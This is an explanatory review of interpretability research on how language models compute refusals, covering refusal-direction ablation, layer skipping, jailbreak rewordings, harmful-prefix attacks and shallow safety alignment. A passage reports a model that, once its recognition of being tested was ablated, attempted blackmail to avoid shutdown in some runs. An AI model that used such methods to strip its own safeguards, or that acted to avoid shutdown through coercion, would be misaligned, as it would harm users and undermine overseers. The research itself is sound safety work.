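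The inputs also differed, since only the post-trained models received the requests in their usual chat format. In an appendix experiment, Weng and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of six models identical plain text and measured them at the same token.

| Model | Total MLP writing, base and post-trained | Share in the final quarter, base and post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1, 6.2 | 25%, 23% |
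| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9, 14.7 | 72%, 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7, 1.1 | 33%, 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7, 4.7 | 50%, 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0, 5.6 | 21%, 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7, 7.8 | 20%, 15% |

Total refusal writing still rose in all six, but the share in late layers rose in only two. Plain text is an unnatural input for a chat model, and Llama's total was about half its total in the chat format, so this test may understate the late concentration in normal use. Even so, the finding that post-training strengthens refusal writing is much better supported than the finding that it moves the writing to late layers.

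The comparison with substitute vocabularies doesn't show whether writing in late layers is specific to refusal. The substitutes are randomly chosen tokens, half of them matched to the refusal and compliance words on one technical property, and a model is unlikely to open a reply with a random token. A specificity of 4.20 rules out that MLP modules were just making large changes in every direction, but they may write any likely opening in the same late layers. A better control would be a harmless task, such as choosing between "Yes" and "No", scored in the same way.

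Weng and colleagues tried three other pairs of word lists, two of them drawn from the models' own replies. Across three models and four pairs of lists, the final layer's MLP contributed more than any other MLP in 11 of 12 cases. But every list is made of output words, so all four pairs are subject to whatever bias the lens has.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reaches a similar division without scoring output words. The researchers sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then checked whether the model's states for requests it had wrongly accepted or refused were closer to the cluster for refused harmful requests or the cluster for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, states grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept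 was closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, states grouped by the coming response, and the same request was closer to the accepted harmless ones.

The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference between the refused and accepted clusters gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

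Adding either direction to the model's states made it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another way to tell the two directions apart. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The first result is more informative, because a push towards refusing should not produce an affirmative answer. The second is weaker evidence because "No" is itself a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction would favour it whether or not the model's judgement of the request had changed.

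Kompella and Mahajan followed the two signals through the 19 layers of Sarvam-30B, numbered 0 to 18. The gap between refused and answered requests along the harm direction was largest at layer 9, where it was only 0.95 standard deviations. The overall difference between the refused and answered states was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.1, so refusing is evidently more than a stronger version of recognising harm. The overall difference grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18.

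Residual vectors get longer with depth, which makes those lengths weaker evidence for late writing than they appear. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in the base version of Qwen3 8B. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports growth of several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers in many models. A difference of 2 between vectors of length 20 and a difference of 80 between vectors of length 800 are both 10% of the vector length. Kompella and Mahajan give absolute lengths and describe layer 18 as an outlier in vector length, so some of the 37-fold increase is probably general growth. Dividing each difference by the typical vector length at its layer would show how much. This problem affects RES less, because the logit lens rescales each state before scoring it.

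Kompella and Mahajan also estimated how much each module contributed to the score of a refusal word. Sarvam-30B has a set of specialised "expert" networks in place of most of its MLP modules. The experts in layer 18 raised the score by 9.5 and the attention module in the same layer lowered it by 8.9, while every other layer contributed close to zero. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar opposing pair, with the attention module a few layers lower. These attention modules do act late, but they oppose the refusal, whereas late suppression requires something that opposes the answer.

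### Evidence for the middle of the network

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, rather than using lenses or probes. They then counted how many more harmful requests the second model refused. Their largest test used 100 requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other one answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and copying all the attention weights produced 8, so this method also points to the MLP modules. Copying the MLP weights also caused refusals of 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen in a similar way.

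To find which depth mattered most, they copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, adding the most effective block at each step. They ran six searches, covering two pairs of models and three sets of requests, and in all six they added layers 8 to 11 first. Those layers are about a third of the way up the models, which have 28 and 32 layers.

The six wins for layers 8 to 11 are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of them depended on a tie-break. In one of those searches, no block produced any refusals, and in the other, five blocks tied with three each. Layers 8 to 11 came first in both because they gave more safe answers of other kinds. In the test with 100 requests, these layers produced 13 refusals, against 11 for layers 20 to 23. When Zong and colleagues copied half the network at once, the upper half produced 44 refusals and the lower half 24. In the other pair of models, the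 lower half did better on two of the three sets of requests and tied on the third.

Refusal could still originate in the middle of the network and be written late. Layers 8 to 11 are too low to determine the first word directly, so if copying them produces refusals, the unchanged layers above must be turning their output into refusal words. Weng and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the earliest sustained refusal writing after harm recognition in layers 14 to 18 of 32.

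Other methods locate refusal in different places. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal-related weights from narrower and narrower bands of layers. In three models, removing them from a few consecutive layers was enough to disrupt refusal. These layers were somewhere between the middle third and the upper half of the network. But *C-ΔΘ* (2026) traced refusal in Llama 3.1 8B mostly to MLP weights in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer, with little in between. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) attributes 38% of the refusal writing in OLMo 3 to MLP modules and a larger part to attention heads. Each method defines "where" differently, such as the weights that transfer refusal, the weights whose removal disrupts it, or the modules that change a word's score, so it isn't surprising that they point to different layers.

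The late layers may mostly choose the wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) switched off a group of refusal-related features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Some refusals changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous, but the model still declined. Weng and colleagues' word lists count an opening "I" towards refusal but don't include "This", so such a change in phrasing could look like a loss of refusal.

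### Failing to recognise harm and failing to write a refusal

If recognising harm and writing a refusal are separate steps, a model could fail at either. Weng and colleagues combined their measurements of both into a diagnostic tool called Sentinel. Its perception score, P, averages the probe readings from selected attention layers, and its decision score, D, averages the refusal-writing measurements from selected MLP layers.

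They applied it to harmful requests that other researchers had reworded in four ways to get past refusals. The rewording that succeeded most often gave the lowest P and a fairly low D. Two others left P higher but gave a low D, which suggests that the model recognised the harm but failed to act on it. The fourth left D almost normal and succeeded less often. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused had higher P and D than those they answered, though P was still lower than for plainly harmful requests.

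Sentinel can also be used before the reply starts to decide whether to add a reminder about safety or helpfulness to the prompt. Weng and colleagues tested this on eight models, mainly with requests the models had previously got wrong. The average of three error rates was 61.57% with no reminder, 38.09% when the decision was based on P, 34.96% when it was based on D and 30.34% when it was based on both. The two scores therefore carry partly different information.

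In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found more evidence of failed recognition. They tested 26 kinds of rewording on 352 harmful requests. In most of their models, successful rewordings weakened the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. But the kinds that weakened it most were not the most successful, so weaker recognition can't fully explain why rewordings succeed.

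They then tried to undo the effect by computing the average shift that each kind of rewording caused in the model's states, and subtracting it while the model processed successful examples of other kinds. In Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate from 100% to about 2%. When they removed the harmfulness component from the shift before subtracting it, 48% of the examples still succeeded. In MPT 7B, another open model, removing that component made hardly any difference (5% against 7%). Loss of harm recognition seems to be a large part of the failure in most of these models and a small part in at least one.

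When a model hasn't recognised the harm in a request, there is no stop signal, so its harmful answer is not evidence for or against a late block. Only failed refusals in which the model did recognise the harm can help to show what normally happens between recognition and refusal.

### Adding a refusal and removing an answer

All three accounts of refusal are compatible with late layers writing the refusal, but only late suppression also claims that these layers push down an existing answer.

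RES can't test that claim, because it combines two changes in one number. In the invented example, the module raised "I" by 3 and lowered "Here" by 1. A module that left "I" unchanged and lowered "Here" by 4 would have the same writing score. Reporting the two word lists separately would be a simple improvement, but the compliance words are generic openings, so even a clear fall in their scores wouldn't be enough to confirm the claim.

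The test described earlier requires tracking a word specific to the harmful answer, which none of these studies did. They give fairly good evidence that post-trained models add a refusal, often in late layers, after recognising harm much earlier, but they don't show that the layers adding the refusal also removed a finished answer.

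## Changing the internals to test what causes refusal

Probes and lenses show what a model's internal state contains. To find out what the model does with that content, researchers change the state and see whether the refusal changes. Ablation removes something, such as a module's output or the part of the residual stream that lies along one direction. Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another, for example from a harmless request into a harmful one. Steering adds a vector to the state. Layer skipping bypasses a layer, either adding nothing in its place or adding an approximation of its usual output that takes little compute to produce.

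A component is necessary for refusal if removing it stops the model refusing, and sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Both tests can mislead. If either of two components can cause a refusal alone, removing just one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary. Adding a component at high enough strength can also cause refusals through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Effects can also be partial. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) patches a state from one run into another and scores the effect by the gap between the leading refusal token and the leading compliance token. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model behaves as it did in the run that supplied the state.

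### One refusal direction, then several

The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Before any changes, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. In each model, the researchers found one direction whose removal from every layer and token position sharply reduced these refusals. Removing it barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests.

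The effect could depend on the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) as well as the direction. On another set of requests, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without a system prompt but to only 22.6% with its default one. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. One of their examples supports this reading. When they added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful". If the direction only made the model more likely to write "I cannot", it would not obviously lead the model to describe yoga as dangerous, although refusals in its training data may often have cited a danger.

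Later work found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, unclear requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any one of them to Gemma 2 9B raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

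Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows how many harmful requests each model refused before the removal but not after it.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

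The mixed direction is still a single direction, so a weaker form of the 2024 claim still holds. Different refusals share a large common component, but a direction computed from one kind of refusal may capture little of it.

Removing a single direction does not stop refusals in every model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one was enough in the smaller Qwen3 models, but that the 8B model still refused about half or more of harmful requests until at least three were removed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing one direction at one layer cut refusals from 57.5% to zero in OLMo and from 100% to zero in Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports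 that in four reasoning models, a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly than in ordinary chat models.

Refusal also seems to have backups at different depths. No single layer of Llama 3.1 8B appears to be necessary for it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched one attention head at a time in cases where a Llama model had wrongly refused a harmless request. Even the most effective heads, all in late layers, reversed only 3 of 49 refusals each. Joad and colleagues also cite work that found "hydra" features, which promote refusal but stay dormant until something suppresses earlier refusal features. With this much redundancy, removing one late component and seeing no change is very weak evidence against late suppression.

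### Whether a mid-layer cause fits a late stop

The directions that Arditi and colleagues selected came from layers between 26% and 78% of the way up the network, with a median of 56%. Their search could not have found a very late direction, because it excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might merely stand for an opening word such as "I". They also removed the chosen direction from every layer, so the result doesn't show at which depth the removal mattered. The depths of the selected directions are therefore only weak evidence that the cause of refusal lies around the middle of the network.

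A cause of refusal in the middle layers is compatible with late suppression. Suppose the direction carries a danger signal from layer 18, and modules at layer 30 respond to the signal by lowering the answer's score. Removing the direction would then prevent the suppression at layer 30. Under early diversion, the same signal would keep the answer from forming, and under response selection it would strengthen the refusal. Removing the direction would end the refusal in all three cases.

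Patches in late layers are just as ambiguous. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tested a 64-layer model on 108 matched sets of prompts. The model refused 29.6% of requests phrased as statements but 8.3% of the matching questions. In seven cases, the researchers copied states from the question into the statement. Replacing the state at the final prompt position removed the refusal in four cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. But a state at layer 52 includes whatever the lower layers have written into it, so it might contain a refusal that the model settled on at layer 20, or a danger signal that layers 53 to 64 have yet to act on.

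Two other results suggest that refusal starts earlier. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that the model mainly constructs its refusal at the token just after the key phrase in the request, before the prompt has ended and so before there is any reply to block. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found that ablation separated different kinds of refusal most clearly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, while layer 31 seemed to deal more with wording. Neither result rules out a further block when the model produces the first token of its reply.

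### Skipping layers

Skipping layers can show whether a model's response can still change after the model has recognised harm. *SafeDepth* examined FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B that chooses which of its upper 16 layers to skip for each token. On one set of harmful requests, ordinary Llama gave harmful answers to 8.33% and FlexiDepth to 41.67%. In a separate test, FlexiDepth also refused more harmless requests (12.0% against 4.4%), so skipping layers did not simply remove a safeguard.

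Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 produced a danger signal at layer 20 but still led to harmful answers. These runs apparently used FlexiDepth rather than ordinary Llama. The researchers then ran or skipped one later layer while the model processed the prompt. In one example, skipping layer 21 turned a refusal to write a fake news report into compliance, and in another, running layer 20 turned compliance into a refusal.

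Such reversals were rare. On the strictest count, which required two automatic judges to agree, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six of 176 prompt-layer pairs (about 3.4%). The other 170 remained refusals. In one further pair, running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. A single later layer can therefore decide the outcome, but it usually doesn't. *SafeDepth* treats the 170 unchanged pairs as a sign that the effect is selective, but redundancy would also produce them.

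Middle layers mattered more than the final layer. In one test, restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 during prompt processing cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring layer 32, the final layer, made no difference. In another test, restoring every skipped layer during prompt processing cut the rate from 41.67% to 9.6%, but restoring them only while the model wrote its reply cut it only to 36.4%. These results count against suppression that acts immediately before the output, unless FlexiDepth rarely skipped layer 32 to begin with.

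In one further example, the researchers copied the layer-16 state from a request about exploiting security flaws into a request about repairing them. The model first said it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then explained how developers could repair the flaws. The copied state apparently pushed the model towards refusal but brought no visible trace of the harmful answer. Early diversion would predict this, but one example is not enough to establish it.

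*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for late suppression. A recurrent-depth model runs the same block of layers several times and can produce its output after any of these loops. Cutting Ouro 1.4B from four loops to two raised the share of harmful answers from 7.9% to 23.6%, while its accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 78.3% to 70.0%. A probe could detect harmful requests almost as well after one loop as after four (0.960 against 0.982). With half its layers removed, an ordinary model, Qwen3 1.7B, solved under 1% of the mathematics problems, and nearly all its replies, even to harmless requests, counted as refusals.

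Stopping after two loops is a cleaner form of early decoding, because the full model passes through the same two-loop state when it prepares the first token of its reply. For some requests, that state probably favoured a compliant opening, and the last two loops reversed that preference. But response selection also predicts such a change, and a compliant opening need not contain any of the harmful answer. The shortened model also used two loops for each later token, so it may have composed the harmful content as it wrote.

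Azizi and colleagues connected this loss of refusal to a direction. Removing one direction from Ouro 1.4B at full depth cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%. In a related model running a single loop, adding such a direction raised the refusal gap (the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones) from −0.17 to +0.22. The later loops may therefore build up the refusal, but these experiments don't show that those loops also suppress an answer.

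### A proposed gate in the last layer

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, propose something very close to late suppression. In their account, MLP modules in late layers produce a signal about harm, and a sparse set of neurons in the final layer acts as a gate that lets the harmful answer out or refuses. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. They paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, patched components from the harmless run into the harmful run, and measured the indirect effect:

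$$\text{IE} = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert_1$$

Each $P$ is the set of probabilities for the next token, and the distance between two such sets is at most 2. A positive value means the patch moved the harmful run's next-token probabilities closer to those of the harmless run.

Ganguli and Moraffah interpret a positive value as a contribution to harmful output. But a safety-trained model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, so a component that produces the refusal would also have a positive value. Differences in topic also affect the value, since a prompt about a cake and one about a bomb lead to different words whether or not the model refuses.

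The choice of models makes the results even harder to interpret. The six models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and four are base models, which have no refusal training. The effects were also mostly small. In late MLP modules, they reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, 0.05 in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 0.01 in its base version. For small blocks of neurons, the effects were on the order of 0.0001, and in most models the late layers had no statistically significant peak. Ganguli and Moraffah infer that a very sparse set of neurons must be responsible, but an effect spread thinly over many neurons would produce the same results.

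The layer-by-layer results are also puzzling. Replacing every state at one layer with those from the harmless run should make everything above that layer proceed as in the harmless run, so the effect should be as large as possible. But the reported effects are near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last one. Either the patch replaced less than the description implies, or something went wrong.

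The idea of a gate rests largely on one pair of prompts, one about making a bomb and the other about making a book. Before patching, the most likely next token after the harmful prompt was "calor". Patching late layers changed it to "shelter", "shell" or a full stop with a line break. None of these is a recognisable refusal or the start of an answer, so it is hard to tell whether a gate opened or closed. Ganguli and Moraffah also tested a variant of Qwen with extra safety steering, in which the average effect fell from 0.0119 to 0.0007. They don't report patches from unrelated prompts, which would show how much any replacement disturbs the output. The study adds very little to the case for late suppression.

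### Removing a model's recognition that it is being tested

One test of safety behaviour other than refusal gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 access to a company's email, where it learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it often wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to find directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and removed those directions from the middle layers.

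The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs it still declined, on ethical grounds. Recognising the test was evidently one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one.

An ablation aimed at a model's recognition that it is being tested may also weaken other safeguards directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They held 5,000 neurons associated with statements about being tested at their ordinary level. These statements almost disappeared, while intervening on the same number of randomly chosen neurons hardly affected them. Refusals also fell, even in runs where the model had not mentioned a test. The change in statements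 about being tested accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals.

Feng and colleagues found that part of these neurons' output also pushes the model towards refusal. When they preserved that part, about half of the lost refusal returned, while statements about tests remained rare. The directions that Gurnee and colleagues removed from Claude could have a similar dual role. Removing an equal number of unrelated word directions would test for general damage. Removing the original directions while preserving any component linked to ethical restraint would test for the overlap that Feng and colleagues found.

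The blackmail result is not a clear case of late suppression either. Before the unedited model began to reply, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", so the idea of coercion was present in the middle layers. But the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. After the ablation, it treated the shutdown as real and, in a minority of runs, reasoned its way to blackmail over many tokens. The ablation seems to have changed that reasoning rather than released an action that a late layer had been suppressing.

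### Released or newly computed?

When removing part of a model's internals leads to harmful output, the model may have computed that output only after the removal, rather than computing it earlier and suppressing it. Because the model produces one token per pass through its layers, at most the first word and a rough plan of a long answer could already have existed. The model can compose the rest afterwards from stored knowledge of the kind that Shrivastava and Holtzman decoded.

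Recomputation can also happen within a single pass. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed the attention heads that GPT-2 small normally uses to choose the right name in a sentence about two people. Backup heads then roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the removed heads hardly mattered. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes similar self-repair in other models. It also notes that replacing a component's output with zero and replacing it with an average are interventions of different strengths, so the choice can affect an experiment's results.

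An intervention can create a cause that the unedited model lacks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching part of a state can change the output as expected by activating a dormant pathway, even though the information the researchers meant to change has no influence on the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) extends this concern to interventions optimised to produce an effect. The same objection might apply to a refusal direction chosen because removing it works well.

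The monkey recordings avoided this problem because they showed a movement building up and collapsing on trials where the monkey stopped by itself. In a comparable experiment on a language model, researchers would first look for the answer during an ordinary refusal, then prevent the upper layers from computing a new one. In the invented example of the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement, "Sparkling" was readable at layer 24 of 40. Researchers would leave the first 24 layers alone, disable the refusal only above them, and stop those upper layers from attending to the words of the request. If the model's first word was still "Sparkling", layer 24 probably held a prepared answer. If the model produced something generic or confused, the advertisements that appear after ordinary ablation are more likely to be computed only once the refusal is removed.

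The upper layers might still produce "Sparkling" from the topic alone, since layer 24 also represents cleaning. Replacing "Sparkling" with "Gleaming" at layer 24, as suggested earlier, would help rule this out, because only a released answer should then begin with "Gleaming". Researchers would also need to run the same test on the acceptable request for an advertisement about bleach alone. If the upper layers couldn't finish that advertisement without attending to the request, their failure to finish the dangerous one wouldn't be evidence for or against suppression.

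## How safety training concentrates on the first tokens

Most of the experiments described so far examine only the pass through the layers that produces the first token of a reply. That pass matters more than later ones because safety training changes a model's output much more at the first few tokens than further on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

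### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues started with 330 harmful instructions and a harmful answer to each, which they generated with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. A safety-trained model and its base model then read the same answers, and the researchers compared the two models' predictions for every token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

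$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token $w$, and $Q(w)$ is the probability that the base model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the safety-trained model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Suppose that only two words could open the reply to the bleach-and-ammonia request. The safety-trained model gives "I" 98% and "Sparkling" 2%, while the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is

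$$0.98 \ln \frac{0.98}{0.20} + 0.02 \ln \frac{0.02}{0.80} \approx 1.48$$

Now suppose both models have read 20 tokens of the advertisement. The safety-trained model gives "clean" 60% and "fresh" 40%, and the base model gives them 50% each. The divergence is only 0.02, so the safety-trained model would continue the advertisement much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues found that divergence in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a fall from about 1.8 to about 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B.

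A refusal opening is also enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the 330 instructions, and the base version of Gemma to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues began the replies with one of five short refusal phrases, the rates fell to between 2% and 16% for Llama and between 1% and 14% for Gemma. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually don't go on to help, so safety training can get most of its effect by making such openings likely.

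This leaves little protection if the reply starts differently. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\, \pi(h_2 \mid x, h_1)\, \pi(h_3 \mid x, h_1, h_2) \cdots$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so making only the first token very unlikely makes the whole answer very unlikely. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases. When given the first 40, it did so in 57%.

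These measurements compare only outputs, so none of them shows which layers safety training changed. Late suppression, early diversion and response selection all predict the same curve. Under late suppression, late layers might push down "Sparkling" at the first token and do nothing at the twentieth. Under early diversion, recognition of harm might divert the middle layers at the first token but not once an advertisement is under way. Under response selection, the refusal might have more support than the answer at the first token and less at the twentieth. The harmful continuations also don't show that an answer was ready at the first token, since the model could have worked out the rest from the opening it was given, as with early decoding.

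### Why later tokens learn less

Qi and colleagues suggested that the training data are partly responsible. Supervised fine-tuning includes no examples of recovery, because nobody naturally writes a sample reply that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model for its own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

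Later work looks for a cause in the mathematics of training. A model learns by adjusting its weights along a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most reduce its error. For a reply $y$, the error is a sum with one term for each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Bach and colleagues argue that the loss terms for early tokens produce larger gradients. They say an early token depends on a short chain of earlier text, while the signal from a late token is diluted across a long context. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the computations behind them receive a training signal from many terms, while a late token contributes mainly to its own term. Safety training would then run out of signal before it changed the later part of the reply, an outcome they call incomplete learning.

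The argument has gaps. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so no weights belong to the early tokens alone. The influence of early tokens on later predictions also doesn't explain why the gradient of a late term, taken by itself, should be small.

To find where learning is incomplete, Bach and colleagues count "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. These are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. But probabilities must add up to 1, so any two models that differ will have some tokens of this kind. The count was also highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model most, and then fell from 45 to 35 in harmful contexts and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. Because it fell in harmless contexts too, part of the concentration on early tokens is probably unrelated to safety.

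Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by predictability instead of distance. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun. Once a reply opens with "I cannot", the base model can already predict much of the rest of the refusal, and training on words that a model already predicts teaches it little. For the correct token $y_t$, with score $z$ and probability $p$,

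$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

The pressure to raise the correct token's score is 0.9 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99.

Their theorem assumes that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives every correct next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to changes in the weights. They then show that this bound holds approximately over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps, so training leaves the later predictions close to the base model's.

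Real models meet the assumption only loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for harmful answers as well as refusals, but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption. At a probability of 0.5, the pressure on the correct token's score is still 0.5, more than half of what it would be at a probability of 0.1, and the bound is too loose to imply anything. Predictability can therefore explain why the model learns less from later tokens, but the theorem doesn't show that it learns almost nothing from them.

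Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a related conclusion for training that penalises harmful replies as a whole. The gradient at each token depends on how much the choice of token changes the finished reply's expected harm. Once earlier tokens have determined whether the reply is harmful, every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, so the gradient is zero.

A refusal that begins at token 80 of a training example should be hard to learn if distance is the problem, because its signal has to pass through so much text, but easy to learn if predictability is the problem, because nothing before it made it likely. Qi and colleagues' measurements favour the predictability explanation. When they trained Llama 2 on harmful answers, the early tokens had the largest gradients and were also the ones the model predicted worst. Their recovery training, described below,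 used only 256 safety examples to teach refusals up to 100 tokens into a reply, which would be surprising if distance were the main obstacle.

### A refusal that waited for the end of a sentence

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request that shows how, inside a model, the opening of a response makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku named the weapon and began to explain how to make it before breaking off with "However". The researchers estimated how likely the model was to refuse at several points in its response.

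| Point in the reply | Chance of refusing there |
|---|---|
| After naming the weapon | Negligible |
| After restating the request in its own words | About 5% |
| One word into the explanation | About 30% |
| After the first specific detail | Very low until the clause or sentence ends |
| At the start of the next sentence | The model refuses |

The model was initially slow to refuse because it had not recognised the harm. When it had only named the weapon, two features related to harmful requests were active at 30% and 10% of their levels for an undisguised request. The model had represented the topic but had apparently not connected it with the instruction to explain how to make the weapon. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated a feature for making the weapon at that point, the model could refuse at once. Activating more general features for the weapon never made refusal the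 most likely outcome.

The model seems to have been ready to refuse before it had a grammatical opportunity. By the time it had restated the request, the features for making the weapon had reached about 80% of their usual level, yet it usually carried on. The chance of refusing rose to about 30%, fell to almost nothing in the middle of a clause, and then jumped at the next sentence. This pattern doesn't look much like a stop process that simply finishes late. In a race model, the response ends when the stop process finishes, so the chance of having stopped should climb steadily over time.

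At the new sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features that mark the start of a sentence to promote "However". Another group of refusal features worked against "However" and favoured a direct refusal beginning with "I". When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the new-sentence features and held attention fixed, the model mostly refused directly. When they let attention change, it kept complying. The key step therefore seems to happen through attention, which their diagrams don't trace, so we can't tell from this case how the layers stopped the explanation.

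This example comes from one prompt on one older model, but *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that refusals are more likely after a sentence has ended.

The first words of a refusal can also constrain the rest of it. In the earlier example of a harmless question about detecting a bomb, Claude 3.5 Haiku implied that the user had asked how to create one. Chen and Lindsey traced this to the opening words, "I do not provide", which had to be followed by something objectionable. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the model ended the sentence with "bomb detection", which the user had asked about and which the model does not normally refuse.

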